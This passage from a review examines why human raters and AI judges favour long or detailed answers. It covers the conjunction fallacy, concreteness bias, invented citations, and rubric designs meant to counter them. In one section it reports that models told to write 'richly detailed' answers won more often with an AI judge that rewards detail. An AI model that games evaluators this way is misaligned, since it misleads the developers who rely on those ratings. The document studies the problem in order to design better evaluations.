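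The weights should be interpreted cautiously. People presumably do not dislike relevant answers, so the negative weight for relevance suggests that the automatic scores overlap or measure something unintended. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers scored well on relevance without being preferred. The tool for measuring specificity was developed for research on company earnings calls and may work less well on questions about history or health. Errors in the automatic fact-checking would also make factuality seem less important than it was. The whole model predicted only 68% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

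About 70% of the sample came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, so most of the results concern posts on those sites rather than chatbot answers. Votes there also reflect who saw a comment and when.

Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The study's researchers attributed the preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

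### Whether longer answers are less accurate

Adding claims to an answer can make it less likely to be entirely true without lowering its factual precision, which is the share of its claims that are true. Suppose each claim a model makes has an independent 95% chance of being true. An answer with 5 claims then has a 77% chance of being entirely true, while one with 20 claims has a 36% chance. Both have an expected factual precision of 95%.

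Longer answers could also contain a larger share of errors. For example, a model might give Einstein's birth date correctly when asked only for that, but give a different date when writing about his life. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested this on 600 Wikipedia topics, half popular and half obscure. They wrote five questions about each topic, asked 16 models each question separately, and then asked for all five facts in one long request.

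Almost every model was more accurate when the questions came one at a time. When a model got a fact right in one format and wrong in the other, the mistake was usually in the long answer. The facts were the same in both formats, so this is good evidence that writing a longer answer can reduce factual precision.

In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. If accuracy fell evenly and each answer were independent, the chance of getting all five facts right would be about 1%. The true figure should be higher because right answers tended to occur together. After four right answers in a row, a model had a 57% chance of getting the next one right, and the chain formula uses that figure for the fifth fact instead of the overall 30%.

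Mistakes also tended to cluster. After three in a row, the chance of a right answer was 24%. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues describe errors as cascading through an answer, and they cite earlier work in which models generated more false claims to support an earlier one. But mistakes could also cluster without one causing another, because a model with little information about a topic will tend to get several facts about it wrong.

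The 16 models were small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and most answered only 30% to 50% of the questions correctly, so these figures do not describe the leading models of late 2026. The long requests also required a model to give all five facts. In ordinary use, a model can leave details out, and it could write longer answers without lowering their factual precision if it included only details it was very likely to get right.

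Hosking and colleagues found errors in only 12.5% of the cautious answers they examined, perhaps because these answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. But they found factual errors less often in answers written in complex, technical language (18.6%) than in those written in simple language (25.0%).

Raters therefore have some reason to be more careful with longer answers, especially since some models' later claims are less reliable than their earlier ones. A rater who becomes more confident as an answer gets longer should perhaps become less confident instead.

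### Why people prefer detailed answers

Errors lower crowdworkers' ratings so little because crowdworkers fail to check facts. In Wu and Aji's experiment, crowdworkers and experts had the same instructions, but experts took four times as many points off a long answer for major errors as crowdworkers did. If crowdworkers had noticed the errors but valued other qualities more, a separate question about accuracy should have revealed this. Wu and Aji asked one, and it did little to improve the crowdworkers' judgments.

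But unchecked facts can't explain why people prefer longer answers, because not checking gives a rater no reason to favour 100 words over 50. The experts, who caught many more errors, still favoured longer answers.

The instructions given to raters may partly explain why they prefer longer answers. Wu and Aji say this preference was to be expected because their judging criteria included the level of detail. A scoring system can also give truth a small share of the total. In *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI answers in ten Indian languages, raters gave up to two points for language, up to two for the quality of the work and one for avoiding invented content. An answer with an invented detail could in principle still earn four points out of five. However, Hosking and colleagues told their quality raters to use whatever criteria they thought important, and those raters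 also preferred longer answers up to a point, so instructions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

People may prefer detailed answers because they are more useful, which would explain why experts accepted a minor error in exchange for a fuller answer, why completeness predicted people's choices, and why longer answers lost their appeal once they became repetitive. But most of the studies recorded only what people liked, not whether the answers helped them. Marusich and colleagues measured people's decisions and found that explanations did not improve them. Their participants already had the relevant facts on the screen, so explanations could still be more useful to people who start with less information.

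People may also take length as a sign of effort or knowledge. The best evidence for this comes from Steyvers and colleagues, because usefulness should not affect how likely an answer is to be correct. But people must also use other signs, since the logic of the explanations mattered in the headline study and crowdworkers responded to an assertive tone. A cleaner test of whether people respond to length itself would add sentences that make no new claims and measure whether the answer becomes more believable.

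The conjunction fallacy may have contributed to these results, but each can be explained without it. Planting errors in answers is a poor way to test for the fallacy, because raters who spot an error know that the answer is not entirely true, and raters who miss it may have trusted every claim in both answers. The fallacy is easier to detect when people are unsure whether the added claims are true, as with the cause of the website failure.

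The experiments with added reasons do involve that kind of uncertainty, but participants judged only the verdict. To test for the fallacy, researchers would also have to ask participants how likely it was that the verdict and the reason were both true.

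## Whether AI judges make the same error

Developers often use a language model as an AI judge in place of a human rater because it is fast and cheap. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) used five language models from 2026 to choose between pairs of answers, at a cost of $0.31 to $7.28 per thousand choices. Experts comparing work for Patwardhan and colleagues took over an hour per choice.

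Replacing human raters with AI judges would remove the problem only if the judges followed the conjunction rule when asked for probabilities and did not reward unsupported detail when grading. A judge could do only one of these. For example, it might correctly rate the short explanation of the website failure as more probable but still give the detailed one a higher grade.

### GPT-5 and 553 people

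*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, with 553 people who had forecast the 2020 US presidential election shortly beforehand. Each person gave 78 probabilities. Some concerned one state, such as Biden winning Ohio, and others concerned two, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri, or at least one of them.

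The researchers asked GPT-5 the same questions 553 times. Each time, they told it to answer as a person with one participant's age, gender, education and home state, and as though the result were still unknown. GPT-5 could see only its last seven answers.

The questions about "at least one" test a rule related to the conjunction rule. "A or B" can never be less probable than A alone, and judging it less probable is called the disjunction fallacy.

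| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" judged more probable than A or than B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "A or B" judged less probable than A or than B | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of the conjunction errors in which "A and B" exceeded both parts | 37.0% | 0.5% |

Knowing who had won the election does not explain GPT-5's low error rate. When the researchers asked instead about the 2028 election, with unnamed Democratic and Republican candidates, GPT-5's conjunction errors fell to 12.9%.

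GPT-5's probabilities that Trump and Biden would win a given state also nearly always added up to 100%, whereas people's totals missed 100% by about 25 percentage points on average. This was easier for GPT-5 because it had access to its last seven answers, and the six questions about single states came first. It no longer had access to those six answers when it estimated the probabilities of most of the combinations.

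Runs in which GPT-5 made larger conjunction errors also had larger disjunction errors, with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 among people. Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that a single mechanism produces both kinds of error in GPT-5. They compare its answers to an early quantum model in which a combination can seem more probable than one of its parts but never more probable than both.

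A simpler explanation for the correlation may be that GPT-5 consistently gives opposite outcomes probabilities that add up to 100%. Suppose it gives Trump a 30% chance of winning Michigan and a 35% chance of winning both Michigan and Ohio, which is a conjunction error. It would then give Biden a 70% chance of winning Michigan but only a 65% chance of winning at least one of the two states, which is a disjunction error of the same size. The two errors would occur together, whatever caused them.

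### Other models and related errors

Some models break the conjunction rule even less often. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested five models in English:

| Model | Conjunction errors |
|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% |
| Mistral Large | 10% |

The differences between these models are uncertain. All the reported rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests that each model made about 20 comparisons, so Haiku may have made just one error where other models made none. Three of the models also took the test in nine other languages, and the highest error rate was 15%, for Haiku in Chinese.

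The same five models did much worse on a related test, which shows that a judge can obey the conjunction rule and still give poor probabilities. The probability of an outcome should rise as the evidence for it grows stronger, but in 28% to 33% of the English comparisons the models' estimates moved in the wrong direction. Cho and Koshiyama also asked models separately how likely a plan was to succeed and to fail. GPT-5.4's two answers added up to about 110% on average, so GPT-5's consistency about the election does not extend to every later model or subject.

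### Familiar problems and edited ones

A model may answer the Linda problem correctly because the problem and its solution appear many times in its training data. The results for Jev, a model made by the company TypeSafe, show why this matters. Jev is a decision model, which means it returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* asked Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev chose correctly all 500 times on the original problem and wrongly all 500 times on an edited version, where it gave the correct answer only a 2% to 3% chance of being right.

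The 500 responses were all to the same question, so they do not amount to 500 separate tests. The researchers therefore wrote 30 more scenarios and collected 500 responses to each. Jev was wrong in 54% of these responses. It got nine scenarios wrong every time and eleven right every time. In two others, reversing the order of the options changed its accuracy from 0% to 100%.

These results show that a perfect score on a famous problem is poor evidence that a model will apply the same rule elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that the results do not prove Jev had memorised the original problem. The edited problem may have been harder for some other reason.

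In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence of memorisation. They made small changes to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. But if there are 15 purple chameleons, each can meet a yellow one, and every chameleon ends up maroon.

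Models that solved the original puzzles often failed the easy versions, sometimes by repeating reasoning that applied only to the originals. The researchers then rewrote some easy puzzles with new settings, such as football fans instead of chameleons. Every model did better on these, so the models could handle the logic when the wording did not resemble the famous puzzle.

Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but the problem persists. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, June 2026) reported that eight models averaged 96% on standard probability exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones. Disguising a problem's familiar wording lowered performance by more than 20%.

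Instructions can also affect the error. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares people with six models instructed to imitate individual people. Every model rated "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" on average. The gap was 0.95 points for people and ranged from 0.49 to 2.70 for the models. A good imitation of a person should include that person's mistakes, so these ratings do not show how the models would answer without that instruction. However, GPT-5 also imitated people in the election study and made far fewer errors than they did.

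### Specific details and citations

The second problem is that AI judges tend to favor answers with unsupported detail. Researchers call this concreteness bias. *OffsetBias* (2024) defines it as giving more credibility to answers that contain specific details, such as numbers, technical terms and citations of authoritative sources. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) explains that when a judge ignores whether such details are true, it encourages models to invent them.

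Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured this bias with pairs of answers that people had already compared. They had a language model add specific details to the worse answer and remove them from the better one, while changing as little else as possible. They then counted how often a judge that had originally chosen the better answer switched to the worse one:

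| Judge | Correct choices reversed |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% |
| o4-mini | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.5% |
| Prometheus-7B, a small model trained to judge | 68.6% |
| Auto-J-13B, a small model trained to judge | 75.1% |
| Seven reward models | 7.8% to 38.2% |

The added detail mostly did not sway the stronger general-purpose models, but it did sway the two small models trained specifically for judging. The results for reward models matter most for training.

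The test may understate the bias of strong judges. After the rewriting, Zhou and colleagues kept only the pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the better answer. This removed pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better, but it also removed any pair in which the details had led Gemini to prefer the worse answer. Some of those pairs would probably have been difficult for similar judges too.

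Lukassen and colleagues tested newer judges in October 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and eight decision models. They adapted their tests from *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a catalogue of biases in AI judges. They sent each original comparison twice so that they could subtract changes that happened by chance.

In one test, researchers padded an answer with redundant sentences. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, but all five language models from 2026 penalised them, often no longer choosing the better answer once it was padded. Padding adds no new claims, so this test concerns length rather than the conjunction rule. The result suggests that newer judges have overcorrected for the earlier preference for long answers, although padding may also have made the answers less clear.

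Another test added an invented book, web address or quotation to one of the answers. For a typical decision model, the share of correct choices changed as follows:

| Where the invented citation appeared | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 66% |
| On the worse answer | 81% |
| On the better answer | 41% |

The decision models therefore favored answers without citations, the opposite of concreteness bias. The 2026 language models also tended to reject the better answer when it included an invented citation. This may have been partly sound judgment, since an answer with a false quotation is not entirely true. One citation, for example, credited Nelson Mandela with a remark about a bird leaving its nest. The researchers point out that only a test with real citations could show whether the judges were reacting to false sources or to sources in general.

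Jev often broke the conjunction rule, but as a judge of ordinary answers it chose correctly 78% of the time, about as often as the 2026 language models (72% to 80%). Lukassen and colleagues cite a study in which Jev became 8.8 percentage points less accurate when the worse answer was written more elaborately, though it did not prefer longer answers in general.

Averaging across several AI judges may not help much, because it removes only errors that differ between judges, and AI judges tend to make the same ones. In the October tests, largely the same comparisons changed the choices of both the decision models and the language models, with a correlation of 0.95.

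The reference scores that researchers treat as correct can be biased too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a yes-or-no question in a benchmark where the correct answer, "no", had a reference score of 2 and a long, incoherent answer had a 4. An AI judge that favored longer answers would agree with those scores and so look accurate.

The most relevant test, asking AI judges to estimate the probability that everything in an answer is true, is still missing. In the studies by Zhou and colleagues and by Lukassen and colleagues, judges chose the better of two answers. Strong judges now often resist padding and fake citations, but those are easier to distrust than a plausible but unsupported claim that Tuesday's update caused the database shortage.

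### Limits of comparing models with people

Jev's error rate of 54% is close to the 58.5% for people in the election study, but the two rates may measure different things. Jev gave the same answer every time to 20 of its 30 scenarios, so its rate depends heavily on which scenarios the researchers wrote. The rate for people came from hundreds of individuals and, as with the facts about countries, may include some ordinary inconsistency.

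GPT-5's lower rate also doesn't show that it would outperform careful human raters, because the people in the election study gave quick first impressions. When Charness and colleagues paid students for a correct answer to the Linda problem and let them discuss it in groups of three, only 10.4% made the error.

Even if a model and a person made the same mistakes on the same questions, the causes could differ. Psychologists' accounts of the fallacy assume human abilities and habits, such as recalling examples from memory or working out why a speaker mentioned Linda's politics. A language model learns from text people wrote, so it could reproduce their errors without going through the same process. Its training text may also include explanations of the fallacy, which most participants in the original experiments had not read.

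Imannezhad and colleagues acknowledge another problem with their comparison to quantum models. GPT-5 made so few errors that the pattern among them may appear only because they are rare. To find out, the researchers would need a task on which GPT-5 often makes errors.

A better comparison would check whether the same changes to a problem affect models and people in the same way. For example, attributing the age to an unrelated man halved people's errors in the heart attack problem. If a model's errors stayed the same after that change, the causal link between age and heart attacks could not have misled it, even if its original error rate had matched people's. Remedies that work on people would then need separate testing on AI judges.

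## Rubric designs and the evidence for them

Developers can guard against the conjunction fallacy by changing the questions raters answer, how software combines the answers, or who the raters are. Researchers have tested some of these designs on people grading AI text and others only on AI judges. The case for the rest depends on laboratory experiments such as the Linda problem and the health survey.

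| Design | Evidence from human raters | Evidence from AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scales for truth, explanation and usefulness | Tested: little benefit for crowdworkers | Tested: improved GPT-4's ratings |
| Splitting an answer into claims | Tested: better agreement about truth, worse about relevance | Tested: catches false claims, misses omissions |
| Rating the main claim before the additions | Inferred from the laboratory | A related test on probability questions |
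| Counting cases out of 100 | Inferred from the laboratory | No known test |
| Screening and training raters | Common practice, seldom compared with doing without it | Does not apply |
| Hidden nested pairs | Inferred from the laboratory | No known test |
| Adjusting for length | No known test | Tested |
| Penalties for unsupported detail, credit for stated uncertainty | In use, but the effect on raters is unknown | No known test |

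### Separate scales

In this design, the rater scores each answer separately for truth, explanatory value and usefulness. An engineer who likes the detailed explanation of the website failure can then give it a high score for usefulness without also calling it probable.

Wu and Aji tried something similar with their deliberately flawed answers. They asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language, and calculated an Elo rating for each. These were some of the ratings for accuracy:

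| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, no errors | 1056 | 1180 | 1200 |
| Short, no errors | 963 | 1040 | 1158 |
| Long, several minor factual errors | 1036 | 1044 | 993 |

When GPT-4 gave only an overall verdict, it rated the long answers with several minor errors above the short correct ones, by 1206 to 1096. When it rated accuracy separately, it reversed that order. Crowdworkers still rated the long, flawed answers as more accurate than the short correct ones. They also gave nearly the same accuracy ratings to short answers with several major errors (955) and short answers with none (963).

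Neither kind of answer in the top two rows of the table contained factual errors, so their accuracy ratings should have been about equal. But the long answers led by 93 points among crowdworkers and 140 among experts. Asking people about accuracy did not stop length from influencing their judgments.

The format may have contributed, because GPT-4 judged each quality in a separate query, while people judged all three on the same form, where a good impression of one quality could influence their ratings of the others. Developers could have one group of people judge truth and another judge usefulness, but Wu and Aji did not test this.

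Defining the criteria without collecting separate scores seems to achieve little. When Jahan and colleagues gave GPT-4o definitions of nine qualities but still asked which answer was better overall, its agreement with people's choices rose only from 69.4% to 69.8%.

Developers usually need a single number to rank or train models, so someone still has to combine the scores from separate scales. Using separate scales at least makes that person choose the weights openly. A medical service could reject any answer with a low score for truth, while a brainstorming tool could give usefulness more weight.

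### How "level of detail" rewards length

The instructions Wu and Aji used for overall verdicts listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. An added claim can earn credit for detail whether or not it is true, and for helpfulness if it makes the answer look thorough. A short correct answer cannot make up the difference, because it cannot score higher than full marks for accuracy. GPT-4 sometimes chose an answer with several major errors over a short correct one, even when its written reasons included those errors.

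When GPT-4 rated answers on separate criteria, its preference for longer answers depended on the criterion. Long correct answers scored 386 points higher than short correct ones in its overall ratings, but only 42 points higher in its accuracy ratings. Part of the drop arose because its accuracy ratings were closer together overall. The gap was 375 points on the helpfulness scale, where a preference for longer answers might be justified because the scale included depth.

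A model can exploit a judge that rewards detail. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 to write "richly detailed" answers that were also relevant and logical. On one benchmark, GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred these to its ordinary answers 70% of the time. Asking for detail alone also raised the win rate, and asking for concise answers lowered it.

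A safer criterion would list the information a reader needs, such as the cause of the failure and the first thing to check, and raters would give credit only for listed items that are correct or supported by evidence. They would then have no reason to reward other details.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Claim splitting means dividing an answer into single statements and checking each one. Raters then don't have to combine many judgments into a verdict on the whole answer, which people may do badly.

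Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied four collections of AI-written summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to a source document. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. The researchers had five language models check each sentence, then compared how well that strict rule and the average of the sentence scores predicted the human labels.

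The average matched the human labels better for all five models in two of the collections, and for three of the five in the other two. All five models flagged at least one sentence in 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful, depending on the collection. A reviewer rechecked 78 flagged sentences from a sample of these summaries and found 61 unfaithful.

These results resemble what the averaging account of the conjunction fallacy predicts, but people may have overlooked the bad sentences. A person who misses one false sentence out of four gives the same label as a person who notices it and decides the summary is mostly right. Splitting could help in either case, because it directs attention to each sentence and software combines the judgments.

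Two studies tested splitting on human raters. In *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), people with relevant professional experience judged 120 summaries of stories and biomedical papers. When they rated whole summaries of stories, their scores for the same summary typically differed by 18.5 points out of 100. When they judged each clause and the researchers averaged the results, the spread fell to 6.8. For biomedical papers, it fell from 11.8 to 7.3. Some of this drop occurs because an average of many judgments varies less than a single judgment. Better agreement also does not prove the scores were more accurate.

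Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-Eval*, provide stronger evidence about length. Six physicians rated answers to 100 real patient questions, judging some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence. A physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 had each answered every question, and the physician's answers were the shortest on average. The average ratings for correctness were:

| Who wrote the answer | Rated as a whole | Rated by sentence |
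|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

When raters scored whole answers, they judged short ones to be less correct, and scoring each sentence separately removed that penalty. It also raised agreement between raters about correctness from 0.74 to 0.90. But agreement about relevance fell from 0.71 to 0.32, probably because a sentence's relevance depends on the rest of the answer. Raters should therefore judge correctness sentence by sentence, but read the whole answer to judge its explanatory value and usefulness.

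The physicians spent 460 seconds per answer when rating individual sentences and 239 when rating the whole answer. Bologna and colleagues found that checking three sentences instead of six gave similar ratings and took about as long as rating the whole answer. Krishna and colleagues likewise found that checking half the clauses mostly preserved the ranking of summaries.

Checking only a sample of claims works for estimating factual precision, the share of claims that are true, but it is risky for deciding whether every claim in an answer is true. If one of eight claims is false, a rater who checks four at random will miss it half the time.

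### Automatic checking, omissions and padding

Language models can do the splitting and checking. *OpenFActScore* (2025) describes the best-known method, FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. A model extracts short statements from the answer, each containing one piece of information, and checks them against a source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of statements that the source supports, used as a measure of the answer's factual precision.

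Later versions changed which claims count. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) explains that a 2024 method called SAFE extended the approach beyond biographies. SAFE rewrites vague references, such as "it", so that each claim makes sense alone, and removes claims it considers irrelevant. Critics found that this last step also removed many checkable claims, and they developed VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims. VeriScore avoids marking opinions as errors, but it also doesn't penalize a model for stating a doubtful cause that nobody can check.

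Factual precision rewards saying little, since an answer with one safe claim scores 100%. To measure omissions, *Beyond Precision* (2026) adds recall, the share of expected facts that the answer includes, with more important facts counting for more. It then combines the two measures into a single score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an investigation finds that the database ran out of connections because of Tuesday's update, but that the fault was in the search service, not the payment service. If those three facts count equally, the short answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, for an F1 of 0.5. The detailed answer has two of the three facts right, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. The detailed answer may well deserve the higher score for overall quality. But it contains a false claim, so F1 cannot replace a separate score for whether the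 whole answer is true.

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested whether AI judges notice omissions. The judges compared each answer with a reference answer and labelled it fully supported, partly supported or unsupported. Correct but incomplete answers should have been labelled partly supported. On one set of questions, GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of these incomplete answers when it split the answer into claims, 46.5% when it used an overall rubric, and 87% when it split the reference answer into parts and checked whether the answer covered each one.

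Splitting the answer was at least as good as the overall rubric at catching common misconceptions. The incomplete answers were artificial, since each contained half of the expected items. When Zhang applied a looser standard of completeness to 60 examples, splitting the answer did better than the overall rubric. The results suggest that judges should split the answer to find false claims and split a list of expected points to find missing ones.

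Padding can also inflate factual precision. An answer whose only claim is false has a precision of 0%, but adding nine true facts about the company's website raises it to 90%, even though the answer as a whole is still false. Methods that count supported claims have a similar problem. *DecMetrics* (2025) notes that a model could get a very high count by repeatedly rephrasing the same true claims. Raters can reduce both problems by merging duplicates and ignoring facts that the user didn't need.

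Splitting an explanation into separate claims can also miss a false connection between true claims. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph about Dick Hanley that could score 100% on FActScore because each fact was true of someone with that name, even though the paragraph combined facts about an American football figure and a swimmer.

An explanation of the website failure could go wrong in the same way. "The database ran out of connections" and "there was a software update on Tuesday" could both be true even if the update was harmless, so the rater has to list "the update caused the shortage" as a separate claim. Raters who split answers differently will still get different precision scores, and *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) reports that automatic methods are also sensitive to how answers are split. The whole-answer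 probability doesn't depend on the split, because one false claim makes the whole answer false however it is divided.

### From single claims to the whole answer

If an answer makes eight independent claims, each with a 0.95 probability of being true, the probability that all eight are true is 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. A rubric that shows only factual precision would leave out the roughly one-in-three chance that at least one claim is false.

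Claims in an explanation are rarely independent. If the eight claims are either all true or all false, the whole-answer probability is 0.95. If at most one can be false, it is 1 − 8 × 0.05 = 0.60. Raters can account for this dependence by using the chain formula.

Multiplying the probabilities of individual claims can also exaggerate a rater's caution. If an answer makes eight independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.92. A cautious rater who gives each claim 0.9 would get about 0.43 for the whole. That would make detailed answers look much less reliable than they are, which is the opposite error from the conjunction fallacy.

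The best remedy is to check claims wherever possible instead of estimating their probability. A confirmed claim gets a probability of 1, so it does not lower the product. Raters can then estimate only the few claims they cannot check, and developers can compare past estimates with what turned out to be true.

### Rating the main claim first

A rater could judge the main claim before seeing the rest of the answer. For the website failure, the engineer would first estimate the probability that the database ran out of connections, then the probability that Tuesday's update caused the shortage, assuming there was one. The engineer would continue in the same way with the payment service, and software would multiply the results.

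This procedure makes a conjunction fallacy impossible in the final score. It resembles the health survey, in which students made far fewer errors when they estimated a part before the combination. The order may matter, since mentioning feminism raised people's ratings of the claim that Linda was a bank teller. Hiding the additions at first would protect the main claim from this effect.

The main objection is that some additions are evidence. A line from the server's log should raise the engineer's estimate for the database claim, so hiding it would make that estimate worse. The rater should therefore see all the evidence first, and then the claims one at a time. A rater can still overestimate every step, so this procedure guarantees that the scores are in a consistent order, but not that they are accurate.

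*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports a related test on AI models. One question described Tomasz, a keen hiker who records every bird he sees, and asked how likely it was that he drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. The models judged the individual claims and their combination either in separate requests or together in one.

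Asking GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash for all the estimates together rather than separately lowered the combination's estimate relative to its less likely part by 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average. These effects were smaller than the 5 points Jhang had set in advance as large enough to matter. Jhang also did not confirm that the models broke the conjunction rule less often. Two of the four configurations already put the combination below its less likely part on average when asked separately, so they had little error to correct.

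Jhang mainly tested whether a model would do better if it gave five estimates with a weight for each, which software then averaged. People can sometimes improve an estimate by guessing more than once. For the statement about Tomasz, GPT-6.1 Sol gave 2% when asked for one estimate, and its five weighted estimates averaged 1.925%. Across the conjunction questions, the format had no confirmed benefit. In later tests on other kinds of problem, asking for weights increased errors by 2 to 4 percentage points. A rubric for AI judges would therefore gain little from asking for several estimates of the same claim.

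### Counting cases out of 100

A rubric can ask, "In how many of 100 such cases would all of this be true?" instead of asking how probable an answer is. The word "all" makes clear that one false claim excludes a case.

In laboratory studies, counting reliably reduced errors only when the same person estimated both the part and the whole, so a rubric should ask each rater about both the main claim and the claim with its added detail. A rater who estimates that 60 of 100 failures would be database shortages can then estimate how many of those 60 the update caused.

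The phrase "100 such cases" is often unclear. The website failed once, and the engineer may not know which other failures are similar enough to count. The rubric can define similar failures as those with the same log entries and recent changes. For a claim about history, which has no similar cases to count, raters could think of 100 claims they feel equally sure about and estimate how many are true. Nobody seems to have tested either version on people grading AI answers.

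### Choosing and training raters

Developers can test raters before they start work. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) hired people with relevant education, who practised on 35 examples and had to reach 90% consistency before they could begin. The raters then listed the key information in an expert-checked reference answer, looked for it in the two answers they were comparing, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Each comparison took about seven minutes, and agreement between raters was 0.65, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

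The tie option is useful for nested pairs, because two answers are equally probable if the added claim is certain. AI judges seldom use it. The best model that Fan and colleagues tested chose a tie in only 9% of the English comparisons that people had called ties, and in 15% of the Chinese ones.

Subject knowledge does not guarantee that raters agree. For *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) chose three specialists in each of seven subjects after a ten-question trial. The specialists marked the exact words that were wrong, irrelevant or incomplete and explained why. Their agreement about which answer was better still averaged only 0.36, ranging from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law.

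The specialists may have valued different qualities, which matters less when raters judge only whether something is true. But checking facts is difficult too. Hosking and colleagues found agreement of 0.64 on whether an answer contained a factual error, compared with 0.94 on whether it refused the request. They suggest using a trained, knowledgeable group of raters and giving them precise instructions and several examples.

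There is little evidence about how much screening or training reduces the conjunction fallacy. A harder quiz about "and" weakened crowdworkers' preference for longer machine-made rules, but it may have done so by excluding careless people. Screening can also backfire if the people who wrote the practice answers preferred detail, because a test of agreement with them will select raters who share that preference. Developers can avoid this by including nested pairs, whose correct order follows from logic.

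### Hidden nested pairs

Developers can also use nested pairs to measure errors during actual rating work. A developer adds one uncertain claim to each of some ordinary answers, pairs each original with its longer version, and mixes the pairs in with the rater's other tasks. For each pair, the rater says which answer is more likely to be entirely true. The developer can then calculate how often each rater, and the group as a whole, wrongly picks the longer one.

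Nested pairs bring the direct test from the laboratory into a rating job. The closest existing practice is the attention check. Hosking and colleagues, for example, used mismatched answers, which raters scored lower than the other answer more than 97% of the time. Yet crowdworkers in the same project missed most factual errors in assertive answers. Passing an attention check is therefore weak evidence that a person judges truth well, and nested pairs would test that more directly.

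Raters might notice the pattern and always choose the shorter answer. The developer can prevent this by including pairs in which the longer answer is more probable, for example because it adds an alternative cause with "or". Some pairs could also serve as indirect tests, which would give raters no pattern to notice.

Measuring an individual rater's error rate takes many pairs. If a rater makes 6 errors on 20 pairs, the measured rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. With so few pairs, developers should use the results to improve the instructions or offer training, not to dismiss raters. A rater with a low error rate may still overrate explanations, and developers would need past cases with known causes to detect this.

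### Adjusting for length

Developers can also try to remove the effect of length after collecting ratings. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, an AI judge compares each model's answer with a reference answer. Hu and colleagues prepared reference answers of several lengths and had the judge use the one closest in length to the model's answer. Direct preference optimization, a common training method, produced smaller gains with this matching than without it, so some of its apparent benefit came from longer answers. Another approach estimates the effect of length statistically and subtracts it.

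Hu and colleagues argue that length affects ratings mainly because longer answers contain more information. Some of that information is useful, which is the strongest objection to adjusting ratings for length. Matching the lengths of the answers partly avoids this problem, because raters then compare how well each answer uses the same amount of space. But a 100-word answer may make three claims or twelve, so answers of equal length can differ in their risk of error. Length matching also cannot be applied to nested pairs unless someone pads the shorter answer.

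Any correction for length has to match the judge's bias. AI judges from 2026 tended to penalise padded answers, so subtracting credit for length would make their error worse. Length adjustment is most useful for comparing models across many answers, once the developer has measured whether the judge favours longer or shorter ones. It cannot show whether a particular explanation is true.

### Penalties and stated uncertainty

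A rubric can deduct points for unsupported details and give credit for acknowledging uncertainty. Raters often cannot tell whether a claim is true, but they can see whether the answer gives evidence and check that the evidence exists. The lawyers' rubrics in *JudgmentBench* deducted points for invented facts, but the study did not test whether the deductions improved raters' judgments.

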